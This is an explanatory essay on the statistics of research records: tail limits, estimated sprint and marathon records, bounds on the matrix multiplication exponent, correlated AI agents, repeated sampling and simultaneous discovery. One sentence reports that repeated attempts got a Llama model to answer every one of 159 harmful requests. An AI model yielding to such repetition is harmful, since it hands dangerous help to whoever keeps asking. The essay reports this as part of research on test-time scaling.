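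The chance of beating the best of N draws is about ε/N, where ε is the exponential luck term with mean one. Setting (1 − Z)^ν equal to ε/N gives

1 − Z ≈ (ε/N)^(1/ν),

so the shortfall falls as N^(−1/ν), and halving it takes 2^ν times as many draws. That is twice as many for ν = 1 but 16 times as many for ν = 4.

The lead and the overshoot shrink at the same rate. The expected lead equals the slope of the expected best against ln N, which here is the expected shortfall divided by ν. A draw that beats a record with shortfall d improves on it by d/(ν + 1) on average.

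| Expected value | ν = 1, N = 100 | ν = 1, N = 10,000 | ν = 4, N = 100 | ν = 4, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of the best | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.286 | 0.091 |
| Lead over the second best | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Overshoot of the next record | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.057 | 0.018 |

With ν = 1, the best result has almost reached the upper limit after 100 draws, but with ν = 4, a hundred times as much research still leaves almost a third of the earlier shortfall.

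How much the improvements shrink depends on the scale, as it does for other tails. If the shortfall has this distribution, its logarithm has an exponential tail, so each record lowers the shortfall by the same number of halvings on average. The first change to Safdar and Saadeldin's image classifier supplied almost 80% of the gain in accuracy, but only 56% of the progress in halvings of the error rate. Percentage points are the better scale for someone who pays for every misclassified image, while someone who needs a very reliable classifier may care more about halvings.

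### Estimating a limit from the best results

The upper limit of a test score is known in advance, but the limit of a sprinter's speed has to be estimated from data. The overshoot formula suggests a way to do this. If the results above some high threshold exceed it by m on average, the limit is about (ν + 1)·m above the threshold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 sprinters have averaged more than 10 metres per second over 100 metres, and that they exceed this speed by 0.1 metres per second on average. If ν = 4, the limit is 10.5 metres per second, or a time of 9.52 seconds. But 200 results determine the tail index, −1/ν, only to within about 0.1 either way. So ν could be from about 3 to 7, which puts the limit between 9.62 and 9.26 seconds, a wide range for an event in which sprinters win by hundredths of a second.

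The econometricians John Einmahl and Jan Magnus used extreme-value theory to estimate the "ultimate record" in 14 men's and 14 women's athletics events in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006, published in a journal in 2008). They used athletes' best performances and ignored how records had developed over time. The ultimate record is the best performance possible with current knowledge, equipment and drug rules, so better shoes could improve it.

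Tilburg University reported an estimated limit of 9.29 seconds for the men's 100 metres, when the record was 9.77. A follow-up using personal bests up to June 2008, *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, put the limit at 9.51. Usain Bolt held the record at that point with 9.72. Fourteen months later, in August 2009, he ran 9.58, closing two thirds of the gap between his earlier record and the estimated limit.

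Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used several fast times from each of thousands of athletes between 1991 and 2023. They estimated a personal limit for each athlete and took the fastest, 9.56 seconds, as the ultimate record. In two decades the estimated limit became 0.27 seconds slower, while the actual record became 0.19 seconds faster. A press release on AlphaGalileo gives a more cautious figure than 9.56, stating that nobody is likely to run under 9.49 seconds anytime soon.

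No sprinter has beaten these estimated limits, but marathon runners have. Einmahl and Magnus put the men's marathon limit at 2:04:06. Haile Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in September 2008, and Kelvin Kiptum ran 2:00:35 in 2023. New racing shoes probably explain part of the later gain, which the definition of the limit allows for, but they were not on sale in 2008 and so can't explain Gebrselassie's time.

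Results without an upper limit can also look bounded. As the number of normal draws grows from 100 to 10,000, the best draw's expected lead over the second best falls from 0.36 to about 0.25 standard deviations. A bounded tail with ν of about 13 would produce the same decline. Distinguishing the two tails would take more than 500 results above the threshold, and few research fields have close to that many.

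### Do beneficial mutations have a limit?

Biologists face the same problem with even less data. A mutation that helps an organism is a rare success among many random changes, much like an improvement in research. Population geneticists usually assumed that the sizes of these benefits follow an exponential distribution. They argued that a surviving organism is already well adapted, so any mutation that improves on it must come from the far tail of possible results, and many common distributions have nearly exponential tails. But bounded and heavy tails are also possible.

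Beisel, Rokyta and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the Extreme Value Domain of Attraction*, developed a test that fits the measured benefits twice, first with an exponential distribution and then with the generalized Pareto family, whose tail index can be positive, zero or negative. The second fit can never be worse than the first. To judge whether it is better by more than chance would produce, the researchers simulate many exponential data sets of the same size and count how often the fit improves as much as it does with the real data.

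Experiments tend to miss mutations with small benefits, which would make an exponential distribution look non-exponential. Beisel and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the smallest observed benefit from all the others, which loses one data point but leaves the tail index unchanged. The same correction would suit data on research improvements, since people seldom report tiny ones.

The test is much better at detecting limits than heavy tails. With ten mutations from a uniform distribution, it rejects the exponential 60% of the time. With ten from a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite, it rejects the exponential only 20% of the time. For most heavy tails less extreme than that, it does so about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. It needs about 50 mutations to have reasonable power against heavy tails. A single organism may not have that many, so Beisel and colleagues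 suggest pooling experiments. Ten experiments with ten mutations each are about as informative as one experiment with 73.

Later experiments found both kinds of departure from the exponential. In 2008 Rokyta and colleagues rejected the exponential for two viruses in favour of a bounded tail, with data consistent with a uniform distribution. In 2012 Schenk and colleagues studied 48 mutations that help a bacterial enzyme resist an antibiotic, and found a heavy tail with a few exceptionally good mutants. The results may differ because a virus growing in familiar conditions has less room to improve than an enzyme that works poorly against a drug.

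If a field has recorded only a dozen improvements, then, a failure to find a heavy tail says almost nothing.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

In one part of mathematics, the limit is now known exactly. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications in the obvious way. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that two matrices divided into four blocks each can be multiplied with seven block products instead of eight. If the same method is repeated inside every block, doubling n multiplies the work by seven, so the total grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

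The smallest achievable power, up to arbitrarily small margins, is called the exponent ω. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Each faster method sets a record by lowering the known upper bound on ω. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the main records up to October 2026, and this table shows a selection of them.

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Fall since the previous row |
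|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.285 |
| 1990 | 2.375477 | 0.147 |
| 2010 | 2.37369 | 0.0018 |
| 2012 | 2.3729 | 0.0008 |
| 2014 | 2.3728639 | 0.00004 |
| 2021 | 2.3728596 | 0.000004 |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | 0.0010 |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.0003 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.0002 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |

The bound fell by 0.43 in the first 21 years and by 0.004 in the next 36. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* that all the improvements of the past 40 years relied on Strassen's "laser method", which combines a starting identity with itself many times and extracts matrix products from the result. They lowered the bound by 0.00016 by solving a larger version of the optimization problem inside this method, with about 7 million adjustable parameters instead of 25,000,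 and by using AlphaEvolve, an AI system, to improve the program that searched for the solution. Zadeh then lowered it by another 0.00002 in a paper dated October 6, 2026.

By then OpenAI had a preprint, dated October 2, proving that ω is at most 2.25. It lowered the bound about 28 times as much as all the earlier work since 1990. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which takes little computation because a few values of a polynomial determine all its coefficients.

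Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned OpenAI's indirect argument into an explicit algorithm. It obtains c + 2 polynomial products from only c multiplications, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. For a given c, repeating this construction achieves any exponent above

(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is 2.367, already lower than anything the laser method achieved. At c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4. (The algorithm is useless in practice, because the matrices would have to be unimaginably large before it paid off.)

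Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the new method has a limit too, because no combination of its ingredients can get below 9/4. The proof leaves open whether another method could go lower, just as polynomials overtook the laser method.

On November 24, OpenAI announced a proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. An algorithm that beat 9/4 by any fixed margin could be used to repeatedly compress a type of network that checks whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the number of multiplications is at least a constant times n², such as 2.5n², which means only that the exponent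 is at least 2.

### What would an observer in 2025 have inferred?

In its last three steps, the bound fell by 0.00099 in 2023, 0.00031 in 2024 and 0.00021 in 2025, so on average each step was a little less than half the one before. Someone who looked only at the curve and assumed that later steps would keep shrinking at that rate would have guessed that the bound would level off at about 2.37116.

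Zadeh's record, as it stood in October 2026, equals that limit to five decimal places. The match is partly luck, since three steps are very little evidence. The same reasoning in 2021 would have given a limit of 2.37286, and the next record was 0.001 lower. Refinements of the method produced several more records after Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described the latest one as the furthest the method could go.

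Even a perfect extrapolation would have been wrong about ω, because it would have predicted the limit of the laser method, and the true limit was another 0.12 lower. By 1990, mathematicians had achieved 83% of the total possible fall from 3 to 2.25. The laser method added 0.6% over the next 36 years, and polynomials supplied the remaining 16% almost at once.

Many experts were wrong in the other direction. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often said they were extremely confident that ω was 2. Aaronson doubted it but had no strong argument for a higher value, and had expected any proof that ω exceeds 2 to be extraordinarily hard.

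As of 2025, ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, was known only to lie between 2 and 2.3713, so the upper bound could fall by at most about 0.37. The lower bound comes from counting the entries in the product matrix, not from the history of records.

The slowdown was weak evidence of a limit, because records in independent, identically distributed attempts become rarer whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. Shrinking improvements between records are more informative, though a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, produces them too. At best, the size of the improvements indicates how much is left to gain from the distribution that researchers are currently drawing from. It can't show how likely someone is to find a better distribution, and in this case every record for 40 years had come from the same method.

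## How many independent draws do similar researchers make?

For 40 years, the mathematicians who lowered the matrix multiplication exponent all used the same method, so they all ran into the same limit. Researchers who share training or tools tend to succeed and fail together, and their best result is usually worse than the best of the same number of independent attempts. The effective number of draws measures this loss by counting how many independent draws would give an equally good best result.

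### Normal draws with a shared part

Suppose research results follow a standard normal distribution, and the results of any two researchers have correlation ρ. We can then write each result as

√ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · I,

where C is the same for everyone and each researcher has a separate I. All of these are independent standard normal variables. C could represent how well the approach that everyone learned suits the problem.

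The best result is √ρ·C plus √(1 − ρ) times the best of the N individual parts. Since C averages zero, the expected best is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent draws, or roughly

√(1 − ρ) · √(2 ln N) = √(2 ln N^(1−ρ)).

*The graph alignment problem* (2024), a work on matching networks, uses the same split to prove that the best draw grows no faster than this. The right-hand side is the approximate expected best of N^(1−ρ) independent draws, so a million researchers with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about a thousand independent ones. The exact figure is nearer 2,000, because √(2 ln N) overestimates the expected best of N independent draws at practical values of N.

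| ρ | Expected best of a million draws | N^(1−ρ) | Effective number of draws | N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.86 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.61 | 251,000 | about 290,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.44 | 1,000 | about 2,000 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 4 | about 10 | 1.1 |

The last column uses a formula that survey statisticians apply to averages. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) traces it to Leslie Kish. The average of N correlated draws has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, and the average of M independent draws has variance 1/M. Setting the two equal gives M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ.

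This formula applies to averages and is easy to misapply to a search. With ρ = 0.5, 20 researchers are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones and a million to only 2, so hiring more than 20 would barely improve an average, because adding people never removes the shared part. But a search keeps only the best result, and the best individual part keeps improving as more people join.

C adds the same amount to every result, so it can't change their ranking. Draw n is still a record with probability 1/n, as it would be if the draws were independent, so we can't tell from the dates of records how alike the researchers are. The lead and the overshoot do shrink, to √(1 − ρ) times what they would be for independent draws.

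The shared part, C, also makes the outcome for the whole field less certain. With ρ = 0.5, it moves all results together with a standard deviation of 0.71, however many researchers there are. Luck in the individual parts moves the best of a million results with a standard deviation of less than 0.2.

Suppose success means beating a level that half of all results exceed. Twenty independent researchers would all fail about once in a million. With ρ = 0.5, all twenty would fail one time in 21, because this happens exactly when −C is larger than all 20 individual parts, and each of those 21 independent numbers is equally likely to be the largest. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026), which studies loans, shows that the chance that all N draws stay below any fixed level shrinks roughly as N^(−(1−ρ)/ρ). With independent draws, it would shrink exponentially.

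### When only a few researchers are alike

Many researchers resemble a few close colleagues and hardly anyone else. If ten laboratories try each idea and get nearly the same result, N attempts contain only N/10 different ideas. The statistician Ross Leadbetter covered such cases in 1983 with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. For a sequence whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and for large N and high x,

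P(best ≤ x) ≈ [1 − S(x)]^(θN),

which is the form *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) uses. The best of N draws then behaves like the best of θN independent ones. Usually 1/θ is the average number of draws in a cluster of very high results, although *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) mentions a counterexample.

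| Tail | Effect on the best draw | With θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Shifts by ln θ | 2.3 units lower |
| Pareto | Multiplied by θ^(1/α) | 32% as large if α = 2, 79% if α = 10 |
| Bounded | Shortfall multiplied by θ^(−1/ν) | 1.8 times the shortfall if ν = 4 |

Each of these effects wastes the same fraction of draws whatever N is. If every idea is tried ten times, a field of any size needs ten times as many attempts to make up for it. A correlation shared by all researchers is worse, because the fraction of draws it wastes keeps growing with N.

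Clusters of similar attempts can also nearly eliminate the best result's lead over the second best. If a rival has tried almost the same idea, as often happens when human scientists make a discovery simultaneously, the two results will be close, though the next different idea may still be far behind.

Correlation between normal draws may not matter in the limit. Simeon Berman proved in 1964 that the best draw has the same limiting distribution as if the draws were independent, provided that the correlation between draws k places apart, multiplied by ln k, tends to zero as k grows. Even a correlation that falls as slowly as 1/√k meets this condition.

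Two correlated normal draws seldom reach extreme values together. If their correlation is 0.5 and one is more than three standard deviations above average, there is about a 6% chance that the other is too. At five standard deviations, the chance is only about 0.3%.

Equally correlated draws fail Berman's condition because their correlation never fades with distance. Even where the limit is the same as for independent draws, finite samples may not be close to it. For heavy tails, *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* finds that persistent long memory leaves the Fréchet limit unchanged but strongly affects finite samples.

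For a research field, it matters most whether even distant researchers have something in common. Human specialists in different disciplines may share little, but all copies of an AI model have the same training.

### How alike are the outputs of AI models?

AI developers already use large groups of copies. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about ten thousand agents running at once.

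In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each question. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

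*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that those scores overstate the repetition. Two answers to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be.

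Models also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when different companies had built them.

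Some wrong answers are common across models, so even independent models would agree more often than if they chose at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the expected agreement from how other models answer the same question.

Research ideas are closer to the draws in the search model. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work that each of 11,683 published papers seemed to build on, and asked for a new idea each time. Of the human ideas, 12.1% aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The study sorted the motivations into seven types. Its entropy figures imply that the human ideas were as varied as if they were spread evenly across about six types, and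 the models' ideas across three to four. However, the human ideas came from thousands of different teams, and one person who had to produce all 11,683 might also have repeated the same few approaches.

AI agents also converge when they do research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. When the copies chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few families of methods. Copies that started from different assigned directions stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a better final score.

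In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the newer Claude Opus 5.5 turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Within an hour, all four had picked the same public dataset as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. They used only 27 of the 447 datasets available, and none ran a controlled comparison of the main dataset with another. This shared choice is an example of C, since a good choice helped all four agents and a poor one would have held them all back.

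None of these figures estimates ρ, the correlation between the sizes of research results. Two agents can describe similar ideas and get very different results, or try different ideas that fail for the same reason.

### What happens when one model tries many times?

The best evidence on repeated attempts comes from problems whose answers a program can check. In data that Bay and Yearick analyse, a small Llama 3 model solved 27% of competition mathematics problems on a single attempt. When it made 10,000 attempts at each problem, it solved 98% of them at least once.

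If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and attempts are independent, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over many problems, however, the failure rate often shrinks only as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how widely the problems vary in difficulty. After many attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a tiny p and take very many attempts to solve.

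Suppose the density of p across problems is close to c·p^(b−1) near zero. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average failure rate is about

∫ e^(−kp) · c·p^(b−1) dp = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a derivation along these lines. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is four times as many if b = 0.5.

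Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires a power law in the density of p near zero. They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get models to answer. The failure rate on each item fell exponentially, as expected. Every harmful request succeeded on one Llama model within the allowed number of attempts, so none was very hard for that model, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

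Repeated attempts at the same problem are almost exactly independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of one model on 500 problems and estimated a correlation of 0.0007 between attempts at a given problem. Once the problem is fixed, the runs are therefore i.i.d. draws with the same success probability p, which is usually unknown in advance.

If p is one in a thousand, at least one of ten thousand copies will almost certainly succeed. If p is one in ten million, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in a thousand. If every p between 0 and 1 were equally likely, k attempts would all fail with probability 1/(k + 1). This is the same result as for the correlated researchers above, because an unknown p and a shared C describe the same thing.

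More attempts help only if someone can recognize the right one. When a small model made 256 attempts at each of those 500 problems, at least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. A proof checker or a reliable experiment closes that gap by identifying the correct attempts.

### What raises diversity, and what does it cost?

The easiest way to get more varied answers from models is to reword the instructions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, which greatly increased the measured variety of the wording. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the researchers did not establish whether the answers were good.

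Assigning directions works better, at least in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* says that the prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so assigning them took little human effort. In the Navier–Stokes work, too, OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents received. But people have to think of the directions, and their ideas may be correlated too.

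Another option is to mix models. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or outperform 16 identical ones. But their agents voted or debated to reach a joint answer, which is closer to taking an average than to keeping the best. A search that keeps the best result would probably gain less from mixing, because it wastes fewer draws when the agents are identical. Mixing may also become less useful as models improve, if their errors keep growing more alike.

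Keeping agents apart also preserves variety. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that discussion narrows the range of ideas a group explores. But isolated agents can't build on each other's successes. Ning and colleagues' agents found far fewer improvements when they couldn't read the record of earlier attempts. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, every new best model after hour 21 combined the work of several agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents cooperate within separate teams and the best team's solution is chosen.

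Unusual attempts are also sometimes worse on average. One of Zhou and colleagues' agents noticed that the whole team depended on a single dataset and trained a new model on other data. The new model scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62, and the agent dropped it after one round of experiments. The comparison favoured the older models because they had already been refined more. By contrast, *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in autonomous runs on Karpathy's task of tuning a small language model, attempts to change something new made up 37% of the total but produced 63% of the improvement.

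Under the normal model, greater variety can raise the expected best result even if it lowers the average. Suppose a more varied group of researchers reduces ρ from 0.5 to 0.3. If the average stays the same, the expected best rises by 0.20 standard deviations for ten draws, 0.42 for a thousand and 0.63 for a million. The change is therefore worthwhile for ten draws only if it lowers the average by less than 0.20 standard deviations, while for a million draws the average could fall about three times as far.

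## What does simultaneous discovery reveal about how crowded a search is?

When researchers search in the same place, some of them make the same discovery, and historians can count how often that happens. These counts give indirect evidence of the correlation between researchers' results, which nobody has measured directly. For example, Brian Potter recounts, in a passage that (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes, that Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone on February 14, 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray. The more common such cases are, the more people are probably looking for each possible discovery.

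### The classic lists

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous discovery in 1922. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor. Robert Merton, also a sociologist, analysed 264 cases in 1961. He also counted discoveries made years apart if the later scientist didn't know about the earlier work. For example, Henry Cavendish died leaving many discoveries that nobody knew of, and according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, other scientists made them again.

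Both lists draw on the historical record, which over-represents discoveries that were famous or led to disputes over credit. They also leave out discoveries with only one known discoverer, so they can't show what share of all discoveries were made independently by more than one person.

Merton nevertheless argued that all discoveries are multiples in principle, and that most have only one discoverer because everyone else stops looking once the news is out. He pointed to how much scientists worry about being first, which they would have little reason to do if nobody else were close. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments.

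### Apples and blindfolded pickers

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce similar numbers. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some of them grab the same apple, and nobody touches many of the others. If λ is the average number of people per apple, the chance that exactly k people reach for a particular apple is approximately

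e^(−λ) λ^k / k!,

which is the Poisson distribution.

With k = 0, the formula gives e^(−λ), the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes. At λ = 1, 37% have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more, so 42% of the discoveries made have more than one discoverer. At λ = 3, only 5% have no discoverer, and 84% of the discoveries made have more than one.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson with λ = 1, for 1,000 possible discoveries |
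|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, whose *Abstracts 1-199* summarizes the work, found in 1978 that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in both classic lists. A year later he used 579 multiple discoveries to compare three explanations (chance, individual genius and the spirit of the times), and chance did best.

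The model also makes it possible to estimate λ without knowing how many possible discoveries there are. Under the Poisson distribution, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is λ/3, so

λ = 3 × triples ÷ doubles.

For Merton's cases this gives 3 × 51/179, or 0.85, which would mean that researchers missed 43% of the possible discoveries.

Unreported duplicates can bias this estimate in either direction. Suppose each discoverer has the same chance q of entering the historical record. The recorded numbers still follow a Poisson distribution, with mean qλ. If q is one half, the true λ is 1.7, and researchers missed only 18%. Secrecy can keep discoverers out of the record. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the method now called RSA encryption in 1973, four years before its public inventors, but the agency didn't reveal this until 1997.

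Simonton suspected a different problem, that historians overlook multiples with few discoverers more often than those with many. If historians found every triple but only half of the doubles, the true λ would be 0.43, and researchers would have missed 65% of the possible discoveries.

### Some discoveries are more crowded than others

The Poisson model fits the top of the table much better than the bottom, where it predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers and Merton had 11. The estimate of λ also depends on which rows we use. The ratio of quadruples to triples gives 4 × 17/51, or 1.3, and the ratio of quintuples to quadruples gives 1.8. If every discovery had the same λ, these estimates would differ only by chance.

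In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found more cases with large numbers of discoverers than a single λ can explain, both in Merton's list and in three other collections, including a list of 1,434 multiples that Simonton compiled over a decade. This is consistent with Simonton's good fit because doubles and triples make up most of the cases.

The likely reason is that some discoveries attract far more searchers than others. If so, a formula that the statistician Herbert Robbins published in 1956 implies that the estimate from doubles and triples is only the average λ of the discoveries that exactly two people made. Merton's doubles had an average λ of about 0.85 and his triples about 1.3, and neither figure applies to the discoveries that nobody made.

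The difference can be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 300 possible discoveries with λ = 1.5 and 700 with λ = 0.02. Nearly all the multiples come from the first group, so the ratio of triples to doubles gives an estimate of 1.5 for λ. An analyst who applied that estimate to the whole field would conclude that researchers had missed 22% of the discoveries, when they had missed 75%.

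### Ripe discoveries, or loose counting?

Chance explains how many people make each discovery, but not why Bell and Gray reached the patent office on the same day. Merton argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people work on a problem, several of them are likely to solve it at about the same time.

Ripeness and chance are compatible, because ripeness can determine when people start searching and chance can determine who succeeds. But ripeness alone doesn't make a discovery inevitable. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) acknowledged that historians usually don't know how many people worked on the same problem and failed, so he warned funders against cutting "wasteful duplication" on hard problems. Funding only one team may prevent the discovery itself as well as its duplication.

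The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that the lists often group different inventions under one name. For example, two people who each build a steamboat may have invented different engines or hulls. If many of the listed cases are like this, the lists overcount true duplicates, and the estimates of λ are hard to interpret.

Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that communication also affects how many discoveries are duplicated. Scientists who hear about a discovery stop trying to make it, so a field can have few duplicates either because few people are searching or because news travels quickly, and the number of duplicates alone isn't enough to tell which.

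### What cleaner data show

Data from structural biology avoid several of these problems. Researchers who work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein normally submit it to the Protein Data Bank, where it usually stays confidential until they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on closely related proteins, whether or not both teams became famous. In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of this research, Clancy reports that 2.9% of the proteins from 1999 to 2017 had more than one independent discoverer.

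A much older survey gives a similar figure. In 1966, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 scientists and mathematicians whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Sixty-three percent said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy calculates that the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%, assuming people are on average halfway through.

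Michaël Bikard searched the biomedical literature for pairs of papers that later papers often cite together inside the same brackets, and found 10,927 pairs. The paired papers tend to have similar text and close publication dates, and journals often printed them back to back. This method is good for collecting examples of simultaneous discovery but poor for estimating how common it is, because both papers need at least five citations to qualify. American patent officials issued only 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014 in disputes over who invented something first, or about 0.02% of successful applications over a comparable period.

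Methods that rely on citations alone have trouble establishing that discoveries were independent. Li and colleagues treat two papers as duplicates if both displaced the same earlier work in later citations. For example, they credit the double helix of DNA to Watson and Crick and, independently, to Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) defines simultaneous breakthroughs even more broadly. It includes cases where the same authors spread one breakthrough over several papers, although such cases are no evidence that anyone else was close to making it.

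In the Poisson model, a duplicate rate of 2.9% corresponds to a λ of only about 0.06. Researchers would then miss 94% of the possible discoveries, but this λ covers only the short period before someone publishes. Clancy extends the estimate to longer periods by assuming that the chance of someone else making a given discovery stays at 2–3% a year, which leaves a 54–67% chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years. So most discoveries probably have no second discoverer who would have made them soon afterward, which is very different from the impression the classic lists give.

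### Two laboratories and one kind of weakness

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had been testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies found the same weaknesses or only similar ones.

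Suppose two laboratories, searching independently, found the same weakness. If each had a 50% chance of finding it, both would succeed in a third of the cases where at least one did. If each had only a 5% chance, both would succeed in one such case out of 39. A single duplicate would thus favour the 50% chance over the 5% chance by 13 to 1, which is substantial evidence that the weakness had become easy to find.

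However, that calculation assumes the laboratories were independent, and they probably weren't. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how a model helped find better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Any competitor that read it had a reason to try something similar. Large language models also learn from much of the same published mathematics. If the same circumstances decided whether both laboratories succeeded, then whenever one did, the other almost certainly would too, and the ratio of 13 to 1 would fall to 1 to 1.

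The joint statement says the weaknesses had always existed. If nobody had found them before, and two companies then did so within months, the most likely cause of the timing is the new tool they had in common. (Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, as the case of Cocks shows.) The two discoveries are therefore fair evidence that another developer with a comparable model could find the same weaknesses, but they reveal little about what mathematicians without such a model could do.

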